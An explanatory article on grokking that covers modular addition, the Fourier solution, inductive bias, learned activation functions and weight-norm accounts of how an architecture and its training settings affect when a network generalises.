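# How a neural network's architecture affects which solution it finds first and how soon it generalises

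## The task, the delay and what "inductive bias" means

In grokking, a neural network fits its training examples early but fails on new examples for a long time. It then starts to get the new ones right, with no change to the data or the training procedure. Researchers have studied grokking mostly on small arithmetic tasks, where they can check every possible input. Some trace the delay to the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of parts that stays fixed while training adjusts the network's numerical weights. Others trace it to the settings of the training run.

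### Modular addition as a learning problem

Most of the evidence comes from modular addition, in which the network is given whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must return the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Adding hours on a clock is the case p = 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a meeting that starts at 10, lasts three hours and ends at 1. Experimenters usually choose a prime for p, such as 59, 97 or 113.

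With p = 113, the entire task consists of 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs (a, b). A typical experiment draws about 30% of them at random for training and holds out the rest. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, for instance, Yildirim (2026) trained on about 3,830 pairs and tested on the other 8,939. There are 113 possible answers, so random guessing is right a little under 1% of the time. Because the task is finite, an experimenter can test the network on every pair it did not train on, which is rarely possible with images or text.

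The network receives the numbers as bare symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols are numbers at all. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares the task to solving a Sudoku, in which some cells of the table are full and the network has to fill in the rest.

The network can fit the training pairs in two very different ways. A memorising solution stores the answers more or less one by one, so it is right on the 3,830 training pairs and close to useless on the others. A generalising solution uses the weights to compute the addition itself, so it is right on all 12,769 pairs. Training accuracy is the same for both. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, contrasts them by size, since the full table has p² entries while a single shared operation describes the rule.

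At each training step, an algorithm called the optimiser computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answers low probability, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. Most of these experiments also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, by one part in a thousand at common settings. Many of them process the whole training set at every step, which makes each step one epoch (one pass through the training data).

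### Grokking and the generalisation delay

Power and colleagues at OpenAI first reported grokking in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of all the pairs for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out pairs barely changed for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

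The team switched off weight decay in that run to show how late generalisation can begin. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other interventions. They also trained networks on 25 to 30% of the table for S5 composition, a task of combining two rearrangements of five objects. In that range, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, training and held-out accuracy rise nearly together. A long delay therefore results partly from the experimenters' choice to keep the training set small.

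Power and colleagues were looking for phenomena that they believed did not depend on architecture, but they noticed one possible exception. Operations that give the same result in either order, such as x + y, tended to need less data than similar operations where order matters, such as x − y. They suspected this was partly because a transformer can learn a symmetric function by ignoring the positions of its inputs.

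*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) defines the generalisation delay as the number of steps between training accuracy first reaching 99% and held-out accuracy first reaching 99%. In the paper's reference run, on addition modulo 97, training accuracy reached 99% at step 1,000 and held-out accuracy at step 33,000, a delay of 32,000 steps. Four other runs differed only in the seed, the number that fixes a run's random starting weights. Three of them had delays of 20,000, 26,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fourth had not generalised when training stopped at step 400,000. Because the delay can vary this much with the seed alone, a comparison of two architectures on a handful of runs can easily mislead.

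Papers measure the delay differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines it as a ratio, which for the reference run would be 33. Yildirim's tables give the epoch at which held-out accuracy rises, without subtracting the time taken to fit the training set. Leaving that time in makes little difference when generalisation takes 50,000 epochs, but it matters a good deal when generalisation takes 800.

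Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, also count from the start of training. They checked accuracy every 200 epochs and used the first check above 95%. In one of their averages, they counted any run that never exceeded 95% as 50,000 epochs, which makes the slowest networks look faster than they are. All 25 runs of their unmodified two-layer transformer exceeded 95%. Of these, 22 later fell back to 95% or below, though 23 were above it at the end.

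### The two kinds of network

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer that several later experiments use as their starting point. Its input is three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. A lookup table called the embedding turns each symbol into a vector of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second vector that marks the symbol's position. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector to which each later part of the network adds its output.

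Attention comes next, the only part that moves information between positions. Each of four attention heads computes how strongly the equals sign should draw on each position, converts those strengths into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from the positions using those weights. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes only the vector at the equals sign. It maps the vector to 512 hidden units, sets negative values to zero (an activation function called ReLU), and maps the result back to 128 numbers. Finally, the readout, a single linear map, produces 113 logits, one score per possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

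Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, write out the same chain, which in simplified notation is:

x = embedding + position

y = x + Attention(x)

logits = Readout(y₃ + MLP(y₃))

The subscript 3 marks the third position, the equals sign.

Later experiments alter nearly every link in this chain. Nanda and colleagues left out layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a vector z to zero mean and unit variance and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

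LN(z) = γ · (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Singh and colleagues put it back at different places, before the attention, before the MLP, or both. Yildirim replaces it with something stricter, forcing the residual stream to length one after every addition, and pairs this with a readout that compares only the directions of vectors. In a separate experiment he switches off the comparison step in attention, so that each of the three positions always gets a weight of one third. This is uniform attention. Zhong and colleagues also fixed the attention weights in one of their models, and they point out that such a transformer amounts to an ordinary MLP.

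A plain MLP has no attention and no sequence of positions. Manir and Rupa's version looks up an embedding for a and one for b, adds the two, and passes the sum through hidden layers to a linear readout. They vary the number of layers and the activation function. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, needed a network simple enough for proofs. Theirs takes a and b side by side, each as a vector of p entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and has one hidden layer that squares its values. It has separate weights for a and b, whereas Manir and Rupa's network shares one lookup table between them.

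Because of this sharing, a network that adds its two embeddings gives the same output for (5, 4) and (4, 5), so once it has memorised the answer to one, it gets the other right. Manir and Rupa trained on 20% of the pairs, and during the delay their reference run had a held-out accuracy of about 19.9%. They call this near chance, but chance with 97 possible answers is about 1%. Symmetry is a more likely explanation, because roughly 20% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set. The architecture was already supplying part of the rule, that order doesn't matter, while the network was otherwise memorising.

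### The Fourier solution

Nanda and colleagues also identified the generalising solution from the weights of their trained transformers. The network encodes each number as the cosine and sine of an angle proportional to it, an encoding known as Fourier features. It then adds the angles, which turns addition into rotation.

A small case shows the steps. Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. One step round the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The embedding places 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, and 102.9° is exactly where 2 belongs. The network never handles the angles directly. It multiplies cosines and sines, using the school identity

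cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its partner for the sine, where w is 2π/7. In the trained transformer the attention and MLP layers do this multiplying. The readout then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2π(a + b − c)/7), which needs only a weighted sum of values that the network already has.

The score is 1 at the correct answer, c = 2, and still about 0.62 at the neighbours, 1 and 3. The network can widen the margin between them by repeating the computation at other frequencies, going round the circle two or three times as fast, and adding the scores.

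| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The right answer scores highest at every frequency, but the wrong answer that comes second varies, so the wrong answers' scores cancel when added across frequencies. Combining frequencies matters more with p = 113. At frequency 1, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, almost a tie. Frequency 14 separates the neighbours better, but an answer that is off by 8 then scores 0.998. At frequency 35 that answer scores −0.990, so its total over frequencies 14 and 35 is close to zero, compared with 2 for the right answer.

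A network needs only some of the available frequencies. The main transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five of the 56, and runs from other seeds used different sets of three or four. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) shows mathematically that the number required grows only logarithmically with the modulus. It also reports counts consistent with this in plain MLPs and in two other types of network, the Clock, which multiplies the two encoded inputs, and the Pizza, which averages them.

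The evidence that the transformer works this way is strong. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its logits. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

Because they knew the solution, they could track how it developed during training. The network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but held-out accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000. In between, both accuracy curves looked flat while the Fourier computation steadily formed. Held-out accuracy jumped only at the end, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. In their experiments, a network without weight decay or similar regularisation did not grok. This does not hold in general, given Power and colleagues' million-step run, but it shows that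 the delay depends on more than the architecture.

### Inductive bias

The training data alone cannot explain why a network learns modular addition. Each of the 8,939 held-out pairs could have any of 113 answers, so there are 113 to the power 8,939 complete tables that agree with every training example, and modular addition is one of them.

When several solutions fit the training data, something other than the data has to favour the one a network learns. In a 1980 report, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell used the word "bias" for any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the training examples. Singh and colleagues apply the idea to grokking, where inductive bias means a tendency, arising from the architecture or the optimisation, towards one solution over others that fit.

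A learner needs some bias to do better than guessing. Suppose it treated all the consistent tables alike. For any held-out pair, each of the 113 answers appears in exactly the same number of tables, so the learner would have no reason to pick one. The "no free lunch" theorems generalise this point. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, explain that no single algorithm can solve every problem well without strong assumptions. They add that this is less discouraging than it sounds, because real problems share a lot of structure and the biases of neural networks suit that structure well. Whether a bias helps depends on the task. For example, a bias towards periodic functions helps with modular addition but could hinder learning on other tasks.

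An architecture can affect learning in three ways that are easy to confuse. First, it can change the network's capacity, meaning what it can represent under any setting of its weights. An MLP that adds its two embeddings can never learn subtraction, because 5 − 4 and 4 − 5 produce the same sum of embeddings but have different answers. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls such hard limits restriction biases.

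The architecture can also affect which solution training reaches among those that the network can represent and that fit the data equally well. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias. This preference is what matters in most grokking experiments, because the standard transformer can represent both the memorised table and the Fourier solution, so capacity doesn't determine which one it reaches.

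Architecture can also affect speed, the number of steps before a given solution appears. Singh and colleagues chose to study layer normalisation because it "alters learning but not model capacity". All the placements of layer normalisation in their main comparison led to periodic solutions of the Fourier kind, but at very different times.

Preference and speed are hard to separate in practice because every experiment has to stop training at some point. A network that has not generalised by epoch 50,000 may never do more than memorise, or it may just need more training.

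### Three views of the delay

Researchers explain the delay in three main ways. Yildirim thinks it measures a mismatch between architecture and task, because a standard transformer has freedoms that modular addition does not require. On this view, those freedoms make memorising easy, and a network without them generalises almost at once. Others attribute the delay mainly to training settings. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) links grokking to the overall size of the weights, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula in which the delay shrinks as the learning rate and weight decay grow. The third explanation is that the order of solutions follows from how each architecture learns. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a network still in lazy training, with its internal features almost unchanged, cannot generalise on modular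 addition unless it sees at least a fixed fraction of all the pairs. With less data, it cannot generalise until it enters rich training, in which the features change.

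## The view that the delay measures a mismatch between architecture and task

Most of the standard parts of neural networks come from years of trial and error on images and text. According to the mismatch view, these parts make some functions easy to learn and others hard, and modular addition is one of the hard ones. A more suitable architecture should therefore shorten the delay.

Yildirim tests this idea by removing degrees of freedom from a transformer. A group at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland has tested it on a wider range of tasks, using an algorithm that searches for the activation function suited to each. Their results are the best evidence for the view, but their reasoning starts with untrained networks.

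### The prior over functions

"Easy to learn" needs a definition other than "learned quickly", or the view would be circular. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, offer one. Take an architecture, choose all its weights at random, and record the network's answer to every possible input. This complete list of answers is the function that the network computes. Then repeat with new random weights, many times over. The prior probability of a function f is the share of random weight settings that produce it:

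P(f) = (weight settings that compute f) / (all weight settings drawn)

For addition modulo 113, a function in this sense is a full table of 12,769 answers. Now suppose that training amounts to drawing random weights until some setting gets every example in the training set S right. The probability of ending up with f is then

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

for any f that agrees with the training set, and zero for any other. P(S) is the combined prior of all the functions that agree. Because P(S) is the same for each of them, the training data rule functions out but never change the odds between those that remain. If random weights produce one table a thousand times as often as another, and both fit, training will also find it a thousand times as often.

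Stated precisely, the mismatch view is that a network memorises first if the wrong tables that fit the training pairs together have far more prior probability than the one correct table. Because 113 to the power 8,939 tables fit, the wrong ones could together be more probable than the correct one even if random weights produced modular addition more often than any single wrong table. An architecture well suited to the task gives the correct table a large share of the prior probability of all the tables that fit.

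### Simplicity bias in untrained networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) for a network small enough to make counting possible. It had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally common, ten billion random networks would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

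A few functions came up repeatedly, and a function's frequency was roughly inversely proportional to its rank. According to the formula that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted, the most common function made up about 1% of the draws and the tenth most common about 0.1%. Extending the formula to every function gives frequencies that span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion draws can confirm only about the first ten orders of magnitude.

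The common functions were also simple, meaning that a standard compression method could describe their outputs briefly. This tendency towards simple functions is called simplicity bias, and it helps when the target is also simple. The same network, trained on various target functions, had higher error on new inputs when the target was more complex.

Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias, however. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) traced the bias to particular components. They fed untrained networks the coordinates of points on a grid and plotted each network's outputs as a greyscale image. They then measured how complex each image was, for example by its proportion of high frequencies, meaning rapid changes between light and dark.

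ReLU networks almost always produced smooth images, regardless of their depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions, the images became much more complex as depth and weights grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the images simpler for every network. Layer normalisation largely removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal values together, as attention does, made the images more complex. Making the network wider had no effect on complexity.

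Some parts of a transformer therefore make its output simpler, and others make it more complex. On balance, an untrained copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, produced fairly compressible sequences. Changing its activation function made them more or less compressible, depending on the function used.

Teney and colleagues then trained networks on a task related to modular addition. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15. The network had to predict, roughly, whether the remainder after dividing their sum by M was in the lower half of the possible values. A smaller M makes the answer flip more often as the sum grows.

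A ReLU network solved the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, it could reach perfect training accuracy but failed on new inputs. Some networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations solved all three versions once the team had tuned a constant that scales the input to the activation function. The harder versions needed a larger constant, which also makes untrained networks more complex. But some activation functions failed even after tuning, so matching the target's complexity helps but is not enough.

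These results don't carry over directly to grokking. The network in these experiments received the numbers as quantities, so it makes sense to ask how quickly the answer changes as an input grows. In the usual grokking task, the numbers are arbitrary symbols. Renaming them at random would make the striped addition table look like noise, but the learning problem would be the same, because the network's random starting weights treat all symbols alike. The jagged look of modular addition therefore cannot explain why it is hard. A suitable prior would have to favour something more specific than "complex functions", such as functions that arrange the symbols around a circle.

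### From common to found first

P(f) describes networks with random weights, but in training only the starting weights are random. To conclude that training first finds the functions most common among random weights, one must also show that it finds functions with probability roughly proportional to P(f).

Valle Pérez and colleagues stated this as an assumption. They tested it on their seven-input network, using two variants of gradient descent because the plain version could not fit the training data. They found close agreement, with some scatter. They called the results promising but said the question needed much more work.

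Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) did much of that work in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training method, which computes each step from a small batch of examples. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starts. They usually stopped training each copy at the first epoch with perfect training accuracy, then recorded its answers on a small test set. The frequency of each set of answers shows how likely training is to find that function first. They compared these frequencies with P(f | S), which they estimated using a Gaussian process, a mathematical approximation to a very wide network with random weights.

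In one experiment, the network learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The test images can be labelled odd or even in about 10³⁰ ways, but a few tens of these labellings accounted for 90% of the probability, and they were the same ones whether the team trained networks or sampled from the prior. The probabilities that the two methods gave each of these labellings typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

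The team also found strong correlations on photographs of clothes, film reviews and a small scientific dataset, using several architectures and optimisers. They concluded that the prior mostly determines what training finds. Settings such as batch size and learning rate had smaller effects.

In all of these tasks, the first function found already generalises. In the digit experiment, the trained networks were wrong on fewer than 2% of test images. Grokking is harder to explain, because the network finds two solutions in turn and both fit the training data. If memorised tables have most of the prior probability, it is unclear why the network ever leaves them, and if the rule has most of it, the network should have found the rule first. P(f | S) also has no time variable, so it cannot predict whether the delay will be 300 steps or 30,000. Explaining the delay therefore requires something about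 the training process. One candidate is weight decay, which keeps changing which weight settings are likely.

Another proposal depends on the order in which a network fits the parts of a function during training, so it could be right even if the sampling picture is wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found that networks often fit the slowly varying, low-frequency parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. This order suits natural images, in which low frequencies dominate, but not parity, the task of saying whether a binary string contains an odd number of ones, because flipping any single digit changes the answer. Zhou, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network*, use the same principle to explain grokking.

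There is also some evidence that the architecture influences the network throughout training, not only through its random initial weights. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues started an architecture biased towards simplicity from weights that computed a complex function, and training still did not lead to complex solutions.

### Learning an activation function that suits the task

If architecture determines which tasks a network learns easily, it should be possible to build one that learns modular addition easily. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tried to do this by changing only the activation function. An activation function takes one number and returns another, so its graph is a single curve. They represented the curve as a spline of about 50 points, spaced evenly between −5 and 5 and joined by straight lines. Moving the points up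 or down can produce a smooth bend, a sharp step or a wave. The curve usually starts flat so that it is not biased towards any known activation function.

The search for a good curve works as follows:

1. Give the network fresh random weights, and split the training data at random into one part for training the weights and another for validation.
2. In the inner loop, train the weights for a number of steps while leaving the curve alone.
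3. In the outer loop, measure the loss on the validation part. Calculate how raising or lowering each point on the curve would have changed that loss, tracing the effect back through the last few training steps (typically five). Then move each point slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Throw the weights away and return to step 1, with new weights and a new split.
5. When performance on the validation data gets worse, stop and freeze the curve. Then use it to train new networks in the normal way, like any other activation function.

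The inner loop chooses weights that fit the training examples, and the outer loop chooses a curve that improves performance on examples not used to fit those weights. Because the weights are new each time, the curve cannot depend on the quirks of one network. The search often got stuck on mediocre curves, so the team ran it several times with different settings and kept the curve that performed best on validation data in a newly trained network.

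Teney and colleagues ran their grokking experiments on an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units. The main task was addition modulo 27, which has 729 input pairs, and they trained on 80% of them without weight decay. ReLU networks showed the usual delay. Networks with the learned activation function converged about ten times faster, with essentially no delay. The advantage held across a range of network widths and training-set sizes.

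The learned curves for modular addition looked like sine waves, with a frequency that varied between versions of the task. The sine shape makes sense because the Fourier solution uses sine waves, which a ReLU network has to build out of straight pieces.

Some of the new networks lost accuracy on held-out pairs when training continued, whereas ReLU networks that grokked stayed accurate. The team could not explain the difference.

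Image experiments in the same paper suggest that the search finds better activation functions for some tasks but not others. On four standard image-classification datasets, learned curves hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smooth variant. But when the network had to predict the label as a number on a scale instead of choosing a category, the learned curve raised accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 42.9% to 54.1%. The images were the same in both tasks, so whether ReLU was a good choice depended on what the network had to compute from them.

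The match between curve and task is fairly loose, though. The team fitted a curve to each of 22 small algorithmic tasks and tried every curve on every task. A curve fitted to one task averaged 54.0% across all 22, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. A single curve fitted to all the tasks together scored 61.5%. These results suggest a mismatch between ReLU networks and a whole family of tasks, more than a separate mismatch for each operation.

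### The same approach in transformers

Most grokking experiments use transformers, and the search above takes too much compute to run on them. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, developed a less compute-intensive version for small transformers modelled on GPT-2. They used splines in place of the GeLU in the MLP and the softmax that produces the attention weights.

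The team trained the weights and the splines at the same time but on separate data, for example 80% of the training examples for the weights and the rest for the splines. Eight transformers with different seeds shared one set of splines, again to stop the splines from adapting to a single network. The team then froze the splines and trained transformers from scratch, using six seeds for each task.

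Four of the eight algorithmic tasks involved arithmetic: addition modulo 97, addition of four-digit numbers, the same addition with the digits reversed, and nested expressions such as (2 − (6 − 1)) × 3 calculated modulo 7. In the other four, the transformer had to copy a sequence, look up an item in a list, check whether brackets balance, or memorise an arbitrary table.

On decimal addition and nested arithmetic, the new transformers learned two to three times faster than standard ones. The team had already set the standard transformer's learning rate to the highest stable value, so a higher rate would not have closed the gap. On some tasks, the new transformers also varied much less between seeds than the standard ones, which varied widely. On nested arithmetic, only the new version reached perfect test accuracy, although the standard transformer fitted its training data. Most of the benefit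 came from replacing the GeLU, and replacing the softmax as well added little.

The modular addition result is evidence about learning speed but not about the grokking delay, because Teney and colleagues trained on 95% of all pairs. With so much data there is no long delay to remove, and the runs lasted only 1,000 steps.

They also trained the architectures they had fitted to each task on the other tasks. The table shows the results for five of the eight tasks. Each number is the difference in test accuracy from a standard transformer after a fixed number of steps, in percentage points. Memorising has no test set, so its numbers are differences in training accuracy.

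| Architecture fitted to | Memorising | Modular addition | Decimal addition | Nested arithmetic | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | +43 | 0 | +9 | −4 | −15 |
| Modular addition | +16 | +16 | +14 | −1 | +6 |
| Decimal addition | +17 | +7 | +15 | +29 | +13 |
| Nested arithmetic | +9 | +3 | +9 | +22 | +17 |
| Copying | 0 | +3 | −11 | −11 | +19 |

Teney and colleagues conclude that the new architectures are very task-specific and that few of their benefits transfer to other tasks, with most of the transfer occurring between closely related ones. Some of the results support this. The architecture fitted to copying is 11 points worse than a standard transformer at decimal addition, and the one fitted to memorising does not improve performance on modular addition.

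But the full results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. Of the 56 combinations in which the architecture was fitted to a different task, 37 beat the standard transformer and 13 did worse. The architecture fitted to decimal addition matched or beat the standard transformer on all eight tasks, and did better on nested arithmetic than the architecture fitted to that task. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from faster learning in general.

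The results in the memorising column don't fit well with one version of the mismatch view, in which a standard transformer groks late because memorising is too easy for it. If that were the reason, memorising should be harder for a transformer suited to modular addition. But the transformer fitted to modular addition memorised an arbitrary table faster than the standard one, and was 16 points ahead after 150 steps. A suitable architecture may work by making the rule easier to find, without making memorising harder.

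The gains on language were much smaller. On a collection of simple children's stories, for instance, new activation functions raised next-word prediction accuracy from 63.7% to 64.4%. As with the image datasets, the search produced little improvement on the kind of data researchers had designed the architecture for, as the mismatch view predicts.

### Whether mismatch causes the delay

In the 2025 experiments, a suitable activation function was enough to remove the delay. This does not prove that an unsuitable one causes it, because Power and colleagues found that plenty of training data also nearly removes the delay, with no change to the architecture.

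A defender of the mismatch view can reply that more data makes up for a worse prior. This is consistent with the formula for P(f | S), since every extra example rules out more wrong tables. But then the delay depends on both the architecture and the amount of data, so a long delay does not by itself measure mismatch.

The way the team obtained the activation function raises a further problem. The search repeatedly trained networks on the same task and adjusted the curve to improve performance on unseen pairs. A sine wave of the right frequency is already part of the solution to modular addition, so the search arguably did the slow part of the learning in advance. The tenfold speed-up counts only the final training run, not the search.

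Teney and colleagues answered a version of this objection when a reviewer asked whether learned activation functions are more like pretrained weights than like architecture. They replied that enough training can erase the effect of the starting weights, while the activation function stays in place. They conceded that a learned activation function carries more information than a typical architectural choice. In the 2026 paper, they describe the frozen splines as settings tuned in advance, not as extra capacity.

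Their better argument is that the curves are reusable. A frozen curve worked in new networks with new random weights. On tabular data, it also worked at widths other than the one used in the search. If a curve is defined by 50 numbers and helps across seeds, it is unlikely to be storing the answers to individual pairs.

The team also checked whether their result was a lucky pick from many searches. On one image task, ReLU networks averaged 53.1% over ten seeds. The best learned curve reached 57.2%, and the average over all searches was 56.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing the best curve.

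This reply deals with luck and with memorised answers. It does not rule out that the curve contains part of the rule, but on the mismatch view a suitable inductive bias should contain part of the rule. It remains uncertain whether the ReLU networks were slow because they had a poor prior or only because of the settings used to train them.

A steeper activation function produces larger gradients, so it acts much like a higher learning rate. The 2025 study tuned the learning rate on ReLU networks, for accuracy rather than speed, and then reused it for the learned activation curves. Some of the tenfold speed-up could therefore come from larger steps. The 2026 study guarded against this by giving the standard transformer its highest stable learning rate. It reported two- to threefold gains, though on different tasks.

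In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) propose a related view that explicitly includes the training data. They compare two regions of weight settings, one with low loss on the training pairs and the other with low loss on the held-out pairs. The architecture and the data determine these regions, whatever the optimiser. A network has memorised when it is in the first region but outside the second, and it generalises when it reaches the overlap. If the regions coincide, the network cannot memorise without generalising, so there is no delay.

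To test this, they trained a transformer on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97 and changed only how they chose that half. With a random split, the network grokked. When they always kept (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side of the split, held-out accuracy stayed low throughout all ten runs, which used different seeds and splits. As they kept fewer of the mirrored pairs together, grokking gradually returned.

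A likely reason is that the mirrored split contains less information. Ignoring order, a random half of the table covers about three-quarters of the possible sums of two numbers, while the mirrored half covers half of them. One network generalised late and the other did not generalise at all, although both had the same architecture, optimiser, number of training examples and rule to learn. A mismatch between architecture and task therefore cannot account for the difference.

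Tian and colleagues still regard the misaligned regions as the root cause of grokking. In their account, the learning rate and weight decay control how the network moves through the regions, and therefore when it reaches the overlap.

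## The view that training settings, not architecture, set the delay

In Tian and colleagues' account, the learning rate and weight decay affect only the timing of grokking. Other researchers attribute the delay itself to training settings. In their view, a network generalises late because training moves it slowly from one kind of solution to another, and an experimenter can speed this up without changing the architecture.

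Researchers who hold this view disagree about what delays generalisation. Some point to the size of the weights, others to the internal features or to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Manir and Rupa tested the view more directly by comparing architectures under carefully chosen settings to see how much of the difference in delay remained.

### Large weights that shrink slowly

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of a network's squared weights, measures the weights' overall size. Liu and colleagues propose that generalising solutions lie in a band of moderate norm around a value w_c, whereas solutions that only fit the training data exist at every norm above w_c. As the norm increases, training loss falls and then stays near zero, giving an L-shaped curve. Held-out loss is lowest near w_c and rises on both sides, giving a U-shaped curve.

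A network with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The training loss is then almost flat, so its gradient hardly moves the weights, and weight decay does most of the remaining work. If weight decay shrinks the norm at a rate γ from a starting value w₀, then

w(t) ≈ w₀ · e^(−γt)

and the time needed to reach the generalising band is

t ≈ ln(w₀ / w_c) / γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay. Liu and colleagues found roughly this inverse relation over about two orders of magnitude in a transformer learning addition modulo 113.

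They also used the idea to produce grokking where it does not normally occur. On a standard set of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and multiplied the initial weights by a constant. The network fitted the training images quickly but improved on new ones only much later.

In the other direction, they took a transformer that normally groks on modular addition, started it with smaller weights, and rescaled the weights to the same norm after every step. Training and held-out accuracy then rose at almost the same time. The architecture and task had not changed, so a mismatch between them cannot by itself cause a long delay.

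Addition modulo p groks with ordinary initial weights, but digit recognition does not. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to how the network encodes its inputs. If it encodes the numbers randomly, the later layers have to classify on the order of p² separate cases, whereas a well-organised encoding reduces this to about p, which takes smaller weights. Consistent with this, the transformer's weight norm rose while it memorised, then fell below its starting value when it generalised.

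### The delay law

Truong and colleagues developed this argument into a formula, which they call the Norm-Separation Delay Law:

T_grok − T_mem = Θ( (1 / γ_eff) · log(V_mem / V_post) )

T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which training and held-out accuracy first pass 99%, so the left side is the generalisation delay. V_mem is the squared weight norm at T_mem, and V_post is the squared norm after the network has generalised. The contraction rate γ_eff is the fraction by which the squared norm shrinks at each step. Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors", so the law predicts how the delay scales but not its exact length.

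For SGD, Truong and colleagues set γ_eff to ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay. They allow it to be larger for AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step size according to the recent size of its gradients. Most grokking experiments use AdamW.

In one experiment, they trained a one-layer transformer on half of the pairs for addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The squared norm, averaged over seven seeds, fell from 4,297 at memorisation to 307 after generalisation.

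1. The ratio of the squared norms is 4,297 / 307, or about 14.0.
2. Its natural logarithm is about 2.64.
3. Weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.999 at every step, so on its own it multiplies the squared norm by about 0.998. The contraction rate is therefore 0.002.
4. The predicted delay is 2.64 / 0.002, or about 1,320 steps.

The measured delay averaged 950 steps. Truong and colleagues predicted 1,322, which also requires a rate of 0.002, although they describe the prediction as using the rate fitted to the shrinking norm, about 0.0014. The fitted rate would give about 1,870 steps, nearly twice the measured delay. They compare the fitted rate with ηλ = 0.001 and conclude that AdamW accelerates the shrinkage. But weight decay alone should shrink a squared norm at twice ηλ, or 0.002, so the fitted rate is slower than decay alone. Loss gradients that kept pushing some weights back up could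 explain the slower rate.

In the formula, the architecture can affect the delay only by changing V_mem and V_post, and the delay depends on the logarithm of their ratio. To double the delay in the example, the ratio of squared norms would have to rise from 14 to 196. Halving the learning rate would also double the delay if the norms stayed the same.

Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs. Within limits, the delay fell as the learning rate or weight decay rose. With weight decay (λ) between 0.1 and 1, all the networks generalised, and they did so about six times sooner when λ was ten times larger. Only three of ten generalised at λ = 2, and none did at λ = 5, because such strong decay interfered with memorising. None generalised within 15,000 steps at λ = 0.01, but the law predicts a delay of around 100,000 steps at that setting.

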